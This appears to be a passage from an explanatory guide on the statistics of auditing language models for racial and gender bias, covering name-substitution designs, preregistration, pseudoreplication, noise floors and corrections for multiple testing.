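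For each of the three domains, they took 12 profiles from Morla and colleagues' benchmark and paired each with 40 names, five for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked profiles in sets of four. In the rankings that tested for bias, the four profiles differed in quality, and each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each list position. With later additions, the audit totaled 40,726 requests.

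The primary test asked whether the Black–White contrast in hiring changes between ratings and rankings. The 36 planned contrasts covered three domains, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants compared with White ones, and women compared with men). None survived a correction that limits the false discovery rate. These are some of the results for Black compared with White names, where a positive figure favours Black applicants:

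| Contrast | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Lending, rating | +0.045 points | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Triage, rating | +0.003 points | −0.015 to 0.021 |
| Hiring, yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Hiring, ranking, as planned | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to 0.20 |
| Hiring, ranking, after adding data | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to 0.060 |

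The primary test found a difference between the formats of only 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this interval does not rule out a reversal as large as Lukk's. His largest rating advantage and ranking penalty add up to about 0.13 standard deviations when converted with the standard deviations in their paper. The primary test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a reversal of that size, so its failure to find one is weak evidence against it.

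The rating contrast in hiring has a p-value of about 0.04. An auditor who had run only that test would have announced that models favour Black applicants. But across 36 tests, chance alone would produce an average of 1.8 results with p-values below 0.05. The lending contrast is harder to dismiss, with a p-value of about 0.0025. If a model were even-handed, 36 independent tests would still produce at least one result that strong about 9% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran say that the rating advantage did not meet their corrected threshold, not that it is zero, and they concede that the data also fit a small, consistent advantage.

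To check that their method could find a difference, they planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They recovered 0.48 standard deviations (0.33 to 0.62) of a planted 0.50, and 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) of a planted 0.25. For planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, they recovered 0.08 and 0.03, but both intervals included zero. The method therefore works for large disparities, but Lukk's ranking penalty was only about 0.06 standard deviations, and the method could not distinguish planted disparities of about that size from zero.

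Their best evidence comes from equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a margin stated beforehand. They set the margins at the largest effects Lukk had published, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. For hiring, they ruled out a rating difference above 0.084 points, just inside the margin. The intervals for lending and triage also rule out a rating difference of 0.090 points.

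Vohra and Ravikiran found that the planned data were too imprecise for rankings, so they added 600 sets of four hiring profiles per model. With all the data combined, they could rule out a difference above 0.052 positions. Collecting more data after a first look is usually a reason for suspicion, but they disclosed the decision, and the new data alone support the same conclusion, with a bound of about 0.055. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of the size Lukk found could exist in either domain.

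The extra rankings were one of five extensions that Vohra and Ravikiran ran after the primary analysis and kept out of the 36 contrasts. In another, they reran two models with step-by-step reasoning, and the hiring rating contrast fell from +0.075 to +0.009 points. Others asked the models to identify the purpose of the requests. When given a list of purposes, the models classified 74% of disguised rankings with no racial contrast as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 5% when they answered in their own words.

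They also reran Lukk's original aid requests on their five models. Both estimates had the same sign as his, but both intervals included zero, and two signs would match by chance a quarter of the time. Their rankings allowed ties, so some of Lukk's reversal may come from forcing models to rank people in strict order.

### A false gap of 0.32

As checks, Vohra and Ravikiran wrote two alternative wordings of the hiring question in advance and tried them on part of the material. Under one wording, there was a large racial gap. Black applicants did score lower than White applicants, by 0.32 standard deviations (interval −0.42 to −0.22). A gap that far from zero would remain significant after a correction for thousands of tests.

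The gap came from how their program assigned names to applications. If a program assigns 40 names in rotation to 12 applications, the first application gets only names 1, 5, 9 and so on, because both numbers are divisible by four. If the list of names also follows a regular order by race, some applications get mostly Black names and others mostly White ones. In this check, the applications with Black names had an average baseline rating of 2.96, and those with White names 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank to −0.01. When they reassigned the names so that every application had an equal number from each group, the gap was +0.01.

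The gap was spurious even though they had fixed the wordings and the schedule in advance. An auditor can catch this error by tabulating which groups get which applications before she sends any prompts. She should repeat the check for every subset she plans to analyse, because a subset can be unbalanced even when the full design is balanced.

Vohra and Ravikiran's planned statistical model also failed to converge in some samples, meaning that the software could not settle on an estimate. An earlier version of their ranking analysis mixed results from this model with results from a simpler fallback. The intervals could not be compared, so they reran all three samples with the simpler model. Naming the fallback in the analysis plan prevents auditors from choosing it because they prefer its results.

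### Searching on one sample and testing on another

An auditor with no particular claim in mind can search widely if she collects two samples. She looks for differences in the first, the *discovery sample*, and writes down the ones she wants to test. She then uses the second, the *confirmation sample*, to test only those differences.

The design with 2,800 tests produced 140 false positives on average when names made no difference. On independent new material, each has a 2.5% chance of being significant again in the same direction at the two-sided 5% level, so only about 3.5 would reappear. If the models have 20 real differences and each sample has an 80% chance of detecting each one, she can expect roughly these results:

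| | Discovery sample | Confirmed in second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences | 16 | 13 |
| False positives | 139 | 3.5 |
| Share of findings that are false | 90% | 21% |

She can reduce the 21% further by correcting the second round for its 155 tests, which is a much less strict correction than the first round would need for its 2,800.

The second sample also gives a better estimate of each difference. Suppose the true gap is 0.1 rating points and the standard error is 0.14. An estimate in the right direction is then significant only if it is about 0.27 or more, which is at least 2.7 times the true gap. The auditor chose the contrast because its first estimate was high. The second estimate played no part in that choice, so it is not biased upward in this way.

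An auditor of a language model can collect a second sample in a day, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan would have needed months of extra mailings. The second sample also costs less than the first because it covers only her shortlisted comparisons. But she has to use new names, résumés and wordings, because the same prompts would reproduce any quirk of a particular name. She can reserve a random half of her names and résumés for the second sample before she starts.

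Alseelawi and Aljumaily will run their whole test twice and count a hypothesis as supported for a model only if the result is significant after correction in both runs. This guards against run-to-run variation, but both runs use the same questions, so any peculiarity of the questions will affect both.

### Pilot runs that nobody sees

Researchers register the plan for a clinical trial before its data exist, but an auditor can query a language model before registering a plan. The auditor could try 20 wordings in private, register the one that shows the largest gap, and run it again on the same résumés. The gap would probably reappear, and the time-stamped plan would make the result look more credible than it is.

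Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to run the final analysis on a model that does not exist yet. The researcher develops her procedure using current models, then registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, precise enough for an outsider to apply. She runs the final analysis on the first qualifying release. The plan must also define what counts as an invalid answer and what share of invalid answers will lead her to abandon a model and wait for the next. Thomas and colleagues reran each invalid answer once, dropped it if it was still invalid, and abandoned a model if more than half of its answers were invalid.

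They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, and in the other, they judged which of two consecutive daily food logs had fewer calories. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. Hacks that worked on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for food logs.

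These rates overstate the protection, at least for the food logs. There, 24% of the 184 usable results passed the 53% bar, and 27% of combinations that had passed on one model passed again on the next, so an earlier success barely changed the odds. With only 100 food logs and a bar three points above an even split, many of the apparent hacks may have been luck. For reviews, 12% of all results passed the bar but 26% of hacks carried over, so some of those combinations probably did push models towards the answer.

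Thomas and colleagues also registered a forecast. Seven combinations had worked on the last model before registration, and six of them failed on the first qualifying release afterwards. Four of the six later models still had at least one combination that worked, so waiting for a newer model would not have been enough on its own. The median wait was about ten days for someone registering on a random day in the period they studied.

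This approach suits a claim about language models in general, but not an employer who wants to know about the model it already uses, since a new release may not have the same bias. For that employer, the auditor can register a large pool of names and résumés and a rule for drawing from it, then take the random seed from a public lottery held after registration. She can't know in advance which names will be drawn, though she could still tune her wording to the pool as a whole. The plan should also list every pilot she has run.

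An auditor could register several plans and mention only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that the registration service AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates, and that the Open Science Framework makes plans public after an embargo.

### Models that change and plans that fix a bad test

The plan in the example names an exact model version, but this may not be enough to hold the model constant. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to use a hosted model to judge unfinished solutions to arithmetic problems, and they preregistered how consistent its judgments had to be. When the model repeated a ranking in the same period, the two rankings had to correlate at 0.90 but correlated at 0.40. In a second campaign, identical requests on the next day had to agree at 0.99 but agreed at 0.78. The request records and the information returned by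 the provider showed nothing wrong.

In a follow-up, agreement was 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 across days, so the passage of time was not the main cause. Three other providers had similar problems. Changes between days can still affect a bias audit. If an auditor runs the White names on Monday and the Black names on Tuesday, any change to the model overnight will look like a racial gap. Running the prompts in random order spreads such a change over both groups. The auditor can also resend a few fixed prompts throughout the audit to detect shifts in the model's behaviour. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, included checks called identity canaries in its preregistered design.

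Zhu and Zhang's thresholds also could not have been met, because some of the solutions they asked the model to rank differed by far less than the model's random variation. They made nearly 53,000 requests and never reached their scientific question. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of those requests would have revealed the problem. Auditors should therefore measure this variation on material they will not use again before they fix any threshold.

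A plan can also specify the wrong comparison. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested for a halo effect, in which a grader who likes one aspect of an essay scores the others higher too. The preregistered comparison used different scoring instruments for models and people, and suggested that the models' halo effect was at or above the human range. A later, unplanned check used the same instrument for both and found no credible excess in the models. The paper reports both results, and the second is more convincing because differences between instruments cannot affect it.

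Alseelawi and Aljumaily avoided a similar mistake. Some of their questions describe two people from different groups and ask which one did something, when the correct answer is "cannot be determined". A model that never gives that answer and chooses between the two people at random would pick the stereotyped person half the time. It would wrongly appear prejudiced if the benchmark were one third, the rate expected from choosing at random among all three options. They therefore look only at answers that name a person and compare the stereotyped share with one half.

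They also reviewed a first batch of 25 groups of questions and found faults in 24. Three prompts asked the model to use balanced terms, present both sides or give the same depth, which was the behaviour the prompts were meant to measure. Preregistration would have preserved all these faults, so an auditor should have someone else review the materials before registering them.

### Searching without a hypothesis

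The strongest argument against a strict plan is that auditors often don't know where a model does harm. Guey and colleagues found that Claude gave a police call about a man standing near a monument with a backpack lower priority when there were signs that he was Muslim. Few people would have guessed this, and an auditor who tested only whether models rate Muslims as more dangerous might have missed it. Affected people may also report problems that no researcher thought to include in the plan.

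Preregistration still allows the auditor to look for such things and to examine her data in any way she likes, as long as she labels what she finds as *exploratory* and says how many comparisons she made. Readers can then treat it as a lead to follow up. The pain-management researchers told readers to treat the analyses in their first study as exploratory because, although they had planned to compare names with explicit racial labels, they finalized their hypotheses only after seeing the results.

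Researchers can also use the label "exploratory" for analyses that follow a change of plan. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a study of how tests of benchmarks go wrong, lists its departures from its registered plan. The researchers dropped one of their models and cancelled a planned check by human annotators, and they withdrew the claims that depended on that check. After registering the plan, they discovered two of the problems they describe, and they classify all later analyses as exploratory.

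The label "exploratory" can get lost in headlines, which is a reason to test a finding before publishing it, even if it is alarming and the auditor may feel that she can't wait. She can usually run the test within a day on fresh names and résumés, because she doesn't need to recruit new patients or employers. If the provider has already withdrawn the model, she can publish the finding as exploratory, along with the prompts and the number of comparisons, and leave others to test it on the successor.

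## What counts as one observation

The plan for the customer-service audit called for 2,000 runs, but the standard error depended on the 40 pairs of names, because a claim about Black and White applicants has to hold for names the auditor didn't test. If she runs "Lakisha Washington" a million times, she will learn almost exactly how the model treats that name but very little about how it treats Tamika or Ebony.

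*Pseudoreplication* is treating repeated measurements of one thing as if they came from separate things. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert defined it in 1984 as testing for a treatment effect when the treatment was not repeated or the repeats are not independent. Biologists guard against it by identifying the experimental unit, which *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* defines as the smallest entity that can be randomly assigned to a treatment. If each rat is assigned separately, two blood samples from the same rat count as one observation.

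The mistake is common even where the guidelines are clear. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed published experiments that treated parent animals and measured their offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46% of the studies, a correct analysis in only 22%, and too little information to tell in the rest. Names in a name-substitution audit are like the parents, because anything peculiar to a name can affect all the answers given under it.

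### Ten names and no racial difference

Suppose a model treats Black and White applicants alike but reacts slightly to individual names, perhaps because one belongs to a novelist in its training data and another to a murder suspect. The names' true average ratings vary around 4.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05 points. Single ratings vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.7, as before. The auditor picks five names per group, runs each 1,000 times and gets these invented averages:

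| White names | Average | Black names | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 4.09 | Lakisha | 3.93 |
| Anne | 3.95 | Ebony | 4.05 |
| Jill | 4.06 | Keisha | 3.91 |
| Allison | 4.00 | Aisha | 4.00 |
| Laurie | 4.02 | Tamika | 3.99 |
| All five | 4.024 | All five | 3.976 |

The gap is 0.048 points. If she treats all 10,000 ratings as independent, the gap's standard error is 0.7 × √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.014. It is then 3.4 standard errors from zero, and p = 0.0006.

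If she treats each name as one observation, she has five numbers per group, with standard deviations of 0.054 and 0.056. The standard error is √(0.054²/5 + 0.056²/5) = 0.035, and a t-test gives p = 0.21.

The first calculation correctly shows that the model rates these five White names higher on average than the other five, and a repeat of the test would probably give the same result. But another five names per group could easily reverse the gap, so the result isn't reliable evidence about race.

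More runs make the error worse. The table shows how often the auditor would declare a racial difference if she tested the ratings as independent, although the groups have none:

| Runs per name | Standard error over runs | Standard error over names | False positives at the 5% level | False positives after a Bonferroni correction for 2,800 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.054 | 11% | 0.05% |
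| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.035 | 43% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.032 | 79% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.032 | 98% | 95% |

A correction for multiple testing can't fix these p-values, because it only lowers the threshold, which works only if each p-value is valid. If all 2,800 contrasts in the earlier design had this structure, with 1,000 runs per name, about 230 would pass the corrected threshold, which is supposed to keep the chance of even one false positive at 5%.

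The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the damage, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to repeated answers. The variance of an average grows by a factor of

1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of runs per name and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between names. Here ρ is only 0.0025/0.4925, or 0.5%, which looks negligible. With 1,000 runs per name, however, the factor is 6.1, so the 5,000 ratings in each group are worth about 820 independent ones. Five names can never be worth more than 985, however often she runs them.

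The auditor should therefore use more names, with fewer runs of each. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) explains that repeating test questions hardly helps once the repeats add little variance compared with the variance between questions. The same rule applies to names. If she spread the same 5,000 runs per group over 50 names, with 100 runs each, the standard error over names would fall from 0.035 to 0.017.

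### Claims about a task

Scenarios raise the same problem. An auditor who tests one nursing résumé can learn how the model treats that résumé, but a claim about hiring nurses has to hold for other nursing résumés, which the model may treat differently. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called ignoring such differences the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells his thought experiment. One researcher believes people handle nouns better than verbs, another believes the opposite, and each tests a small random sample of words. If neither allows for differences between words, both can find significant support for their hypotheses.

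A name-substitution audit has some protection, since both groups get the same scenarios and a weak résumé lowers everyone's rating. But the gap itself may differ between scenarios. With k names per group, m scenarios and N runs per group, the standard error of the overall gap is roughly given by

SE² = 2 × (SD of names)²/k + (SD of the gap across scenarios)²/m + 2 × (SD of runs)²/N.

Suppose the gap varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the auditor uses five names per group, 12 scenarios and 100 runs of each combination, or 6,000 runs per group. The standard error is 0.045. Unlimited runs with the same names and scenarios would lower it only to 0.043. Doubling the names and the scenarios and cutting the runs per combination to 25 would lower it to 0.033 with the same total number of runs.

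The 6,600 answers about religion in Guey and colleagues' police-dispatch audit came from only five pairs of transcripts. Even if all five had shown a gap in the same direction, a test that swaps the labels on whole calls could not give a p-value below 2/32 = 0.0625. The results are good evidence about those five calls, but a claim about how models handle calls about Muslims in general would need many more calls.

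Paraphrases don't count as new scenarios. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how models develop harmful behaviour, one set of 670 scored items contained only 52 distinct prompts once the researchers grouped paraphrases and repeats.

What counts as one observation depends on the claim. If an employer will only ever use one job description, the auditor doesn't need to generalise beyond it and can treat it as fixed. She can rarely do the same with names, because the employer doesn't know who will apply.

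### Relabelling names, and 1.9 billion answers

The simplest remedy is to average all the answers under each name and test the averages, as in the t-test above. A permutation test uses the same averages but doesn't assume that they follow a bell curve. There are 252 ways to divide the ten names into two groups of five. In 56 of them, the gap is at least 0.048 in either direction, so p = 56/252 = 0.22. The auditor must move whole names between groups, because shuffling the labels on individual ratings would give the misleading 0.0006 again.

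With five names per group, the smallest possible p-value from the permutation test is 2/252 = 0.008, which is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction for more than six tests. Matching the names in pairs and swapping labels only within pairs would raise that minimum to 0.0625. With ten unmatched names per group, there are 184,756 ways to divide the names, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001.

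In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) used this approach on about 1.9 billion data points. They inserted the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies into sentences that already determine the right answer. In one sentence, a country's funding claims collapse when its partners ask for verification, so a model should judge the country not credible whether it is Sweden or Algeria. They used 12 tasks with about 1,000 sentences each, 16 models, three languages and four prompt formats.

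At that scale, nearly any difference would be significant if every answer counted separately. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore standardised each answer against those for the other entities in the same sentence, then averaged the results into one value per entity. For a politician, that value is an average over about 797,000 answers. To compare two groups of entities, they used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the values and compares the ranking with those expected if the group labels were assigned at random. When the same entities appeared under two conditions, such as English and Chinese prompts, they calculated the difference for each entity and applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to those differences.

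Women politicians averaged 0.075 and men −0.019 (p < 0.01). This comparison counts each politician as one observation, so it compares about 200 women with 780 men instead of hundreds of millions of answers. That is the right unit for a claim about politicians, but the two groups may still differ in ways other than gender. In the sample, women make up 30% of politicians on the left and far left but only 13% on the right and far right. The models also favoured the left, so part of the gender gap may be due to political leaning.

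Entities are the wrong unit for some of the paper's other claims. Elbouanani and colleagues report that larger models are more biased than smaller ones (0.105 against 0.076, p < 0.01). This claim is about models, and they tested 16. Testing another thousand companies would make the p-value smaller without adding evidence about model size.

### Clustered errors and random effects

An auditor can also keep every answer in the analysis and adjust the standard error. *Clustered standard errors* allow answers from the same name or scenario to resemble each other. Miller gives the formula for an average of n answers:

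clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × the sum, over all ordered pairs of different answers in the same cluster, of the product of their deviations from the overall average.

If answers within a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel out and the ordinary standard error remains. If they tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula.

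The adjustment is unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and reports that a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. An auditor with ten names should use the permutation test.

A researcher also has to cluster on the right unit. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* checks its racial gaps by resampling whole job postings, which accounts for similarity among answers to applications for the same job. An audit that reused a few names across thousands of postings would also need to account for similarity among answers to applications with the same name.

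A *random-effects model* can treat both names and scenarios as samples from larger populations and estimate how much each varies. It also pulls noisy estimates for individual names towards their common mean, a form of partial pooling. In brain-imaging research, *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* found that adding random effects for the pictures or words shown to participants often cut standardised effects by half or more.

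Vohra and Ravikiran included random effects for each name, profile and set of ranked candidates. A random effect for each profile allows some applicants to be stronger than others, but it doesn't allow the racial gap to vary between profiles. That requires a second random effect, called a random slope, which they do not describe. They did rerun the analysis without each name and each profile in turn, which would reveal whether the result depended on any one of them. They acknowledge that 12 profiles per domain are few to generalise from.

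### Measuring the noise floor

Repeated runs of an identical prompt measure the noise floor, which is how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. An auditor needs that figure to interpret a flip rate, but repeated runs don't add names to the sample.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the floor for AI agents that handle invented patients. The agent triages a patient, orders tests, reads the results, decides on admission, prescribes and writes up the case. They ran 16 cases ten times each with nothing changed and recorded six yes-or-no decisions. For each case and decision, they compared every pair of runs. If k of R runs give a yes, the share of pairs that disagree is

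k(R − k) / [R(R − 1)/2],

so seven yeses in ten runs give 21 disagreeing pairs out of 45, or 47%. These are the averages over the 16 cases for two of the six models they tested:

| Decision | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Prescribe an opioid | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| Refer to another service | 7.5% | 33.1% |
| Triage as urgent | 7.6% | 43.9% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% | 22.1% |
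| Advise caution over a controlled drug | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| All six | 8.7% | 21.5% |

Across the six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither model size nor maker explained the order. An auditor therefore can't use another model's floor, or apply one overall figure to different decisions. The figure for controlled drugs may be high partly because the prompt gave the agent no criteria for when to advise caution.

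The floor is an estimate that depends on the number of cases. Claude's floor of 8.7% comes from 4,320 comparisons. If these were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 7.8% to 9.5%. Bellibatlu and colleagues resampled whole cases instead and got 5.6% to 11.7%. An earlier attempt with four cases gave a floor of 13.6%.

Auditors often try to remove the noise by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this, three of the four models they ran on their own computer gave the same answers every time, but a model hosted by an outside provider still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four models as judges of other models' answers at temperature zero. The lowest rate at which verdicts changed between runs was 0.13%, and the highest was between 5% and 10%.

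Temperature zero can also distort the bias. If a name raises the chance of an interview from 45% to 55%, a model that always gives its likeliest answer goes from never offering an interview to always offering one. If another name raises the chance from 60% to 90%, the answer doesn't change. The auditor should use the employer's setting and measure the floor at that setting.

### Comparing a flip rate with the floor

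If the demographic cue has no effect, the expected flip rate equals the floor. If the cue changes the probability of a yes by δ, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average of the two conditions' floors + δ².

A real effect of 10 percentage points therefore adds only one point to the flip rate:

| Chance of yes, White name | Chance of yes, Black name | Floor, White name | Average of both floors | Expected flip rate |
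|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 30% | 40% | 42% | 45% | 46% |
| 70% | 80% | 42% | 37% | 38% |

In the last row, the flip rate is below the noise floor for the White name, even though the name has a real effect. An auditor who measured the floor only under the White name would wrongly clear the model. She has to run both versions repeatedly, in random order. Even then, a flip rate no higher than the average floor doesn't show that the model is fair. This matters for audits that compare their estimates with a noise floor, such as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

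McNemar's test is much more sensitive than the flip rate because it uses the direction of the changes. It takes only the cases in which the two answers differ and checks whether one version received most of the yeses. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a cue that raises the probability of a yes by 10 percentage points in every case, with one run per version. The test detected the effect 44% of the time with 100 cases and 94% with 300, while the flip rate rose less than one point above the floor. But when the cue raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test detected the effect only 5% of the time with 300 cases. To find opposing effects like these, the auditor needs to run each case repeatedly under both versions.

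A flip rate well above the floor shows that something in the prompt affects the model's decisions, but that factor may have nothing to do with demographics. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), rerunning a bias test with different random seeds changed 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions. Swapping the order of the answer options changed between 38% and 73% of decisions in some models. If an auditor lets the order differ between two groups, the flip rate could be many times the floor even if the model has no demographic bias.

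Bellibatlu and colleagues had a similar problem in a pilot with four cases. Changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, flipped 6 of 24 decisions, while rerunning the supposedly identical prompt flipped 5. They later found that the reference prompt for the prescribing step had extra wording, because the model had declined the first version. Changing the patient's eye colour, an irrelevant detail, flipped 2 of 24. Four cases are too few to draw conclusions from these counts, but a control like the eye-colour change is worth copying.

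The most useful control for a claim about race is to swap one name for another from the same group. Rerunning the test with "Emily" measures only the variation between runs, while replacing "Emily" with "Anne" also measures the variation between names. In the ten invented averages, two names differ on average by 0.068 points if both are White, 0.070 if both are Black, and 0.070 if one is White and the other Black.

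## Choosing the family of tests and the correction

An auditor who uses names rather than individual answers as the unit of analysis gets a p-value she can trust for each contrast, but she still has to correct for the number of contrasts. She has to choose a correction procedure and the family of tests it covers. Researchers usually name the procedure and say much less about the family, although the choice of family often has more effect on which findings remain significant.

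### Four procedures and ten p-values

Suppose an audit produces ten p-values: 0.001, 0.0052, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018, 0.041, 0.09, 0.22, 0.48 and 0.81. Six are below 0.05. The number of tests is m, and the error rate the auditor will accept is α, here 5%.

In the one-step *Bonferroni* correction, the researcher divides α by the number of tests, m, and calls a contrast statistically significant if its p-value is at or below the result. For ten tests at α = 0.05, that threshold is 0.005.

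*Holm's procedure*, from 1979, relaxes the threshold after each success:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and declare every contrast before it real.

*Benjamini–Hochberg*, from 1995, looks for the last success instead of the first failure:

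1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the i-th smallest the threshold i × α/m.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold. Declare that contrast real, along with every contrast that has a smaller p-value.

The 2001 *Benjamini–Yekutieli* procedure follows the same steps but divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold |
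|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 0.008 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 0.018 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 0.041 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 0.09 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
| 0.22 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 0.48 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
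| 0.81 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| Declared real | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The contrast with p = 0.0052 narrowly fails Bonferroni but passes Holm, because Holm's threshold has risen to 0.0056 by then. Holm stops at p = 0.008, which is above the next threshold of 0.0063. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts every contrast up to p = 0.018. It can also accept a p-value that misses its individual threshold if a larger one meets its own. For example, if an audit has only two tests, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.045, the smaller misses its threshold of 0.025, but both count as significant because the larger meets its threshold of 0.05.

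Holm gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant contrasts. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a study of why people disagree when labelling text, uses Holm for this reason. In practice the gain is often small. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested audit methods on datasets with planted effects and found that Holm flagged almost the same results as Bonferroni. Holm helps most when nearly all the contrasts are significant. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a case with seven candidate rules for evaluating models, each tested against an error tolerance. One rule had p = 0.0397, far above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0071. Because the other six had already passed, its threshold under Holm was 0.05, and it passed too.

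Bonferroni still has one advantage, which is that it comes with matching confidence intervals. An auditor with ten contrasts can simply report 99.5% intervals.

### What the procedures guarantee when tests overlap

Bonferroni and Holm limit the family-wise error rate regardless of how the tests depend on each other. For Bonferroni, the chance of any error is at most the sum of the individual chances, so ten tests with a 0.5% chance of error each have at most a 5% chance of any error. For Holm, suppose m₀ of the m contrasts have no true difference. When the procedure first wrongly declares one of these significant, it has declared at most m − m₀ others significant, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ p-values falls that low is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

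Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate. The proof covers independent tests and tests with a particular kind of positive dependence, in which a low p-value on one makes low p-values on the others more likely. One-sided comparisons with a shared reference group usually qualify. Two-sided ones generally do not, though in simulations their false discovery rate usually stays near or below the nominal 5%. Under the worst possible dependence, the limit for ten tests rises to 5% × 2.93 = 14.6%. Benjamini–Yekutieli divides the significance thresholds by that same factor, so its guarantee holds under any dependence, but it is much stricter, as the table shows.

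Benjamini–Hochberg limits the share of false findings only on average across many audits, so a single audit can still contain many of them. This limit also depends on valid p-values. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects than Bonferroni did, but a much smaller share of its findings were correct. Since the procedure should keep that share high on average, its input p-values were probably too small.

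An auditor who already shuffles group labels can use a method that Westfall and Young described in 1993. In each shuffle, she records the smallest p-value among all her tests, and she sets her threshold at the 5th percentile of these minima. Shuffling preserves the dependence between the tests, so this threshold is less strict than Bonferroni's when the tests are correlated. As before, she has to keep all the responses for a name together when she shuffles.

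### How the family changes the answer

Suppose that the ten p-values came from five contrasts on ratings and five on salary offers, and that the auditor treats each outcome as its own family. The ratings have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.018, 0.09 and 0.48, and the salaries have the other five. Holm's correction now gives two significant contrasts in each family, or four in all, compared with two when she corrected all ten together. The data are the same, but she has less protection against false positives. Each family has up to a 5% chance of containing one, so the chance for the whole audit can reach 10%.

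*MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, divides its tests of whether certain fixes reduce bias into two families. It applies the Holm correction separately to 72 tests of violent content and 96 tests of unequal decisions. Separate families are reasonable if the two outcomes support separate claims. But a reader who takes the results as evidence for one claim, that the fixes reduce bias in some way, should treat all 168 tests as one family.

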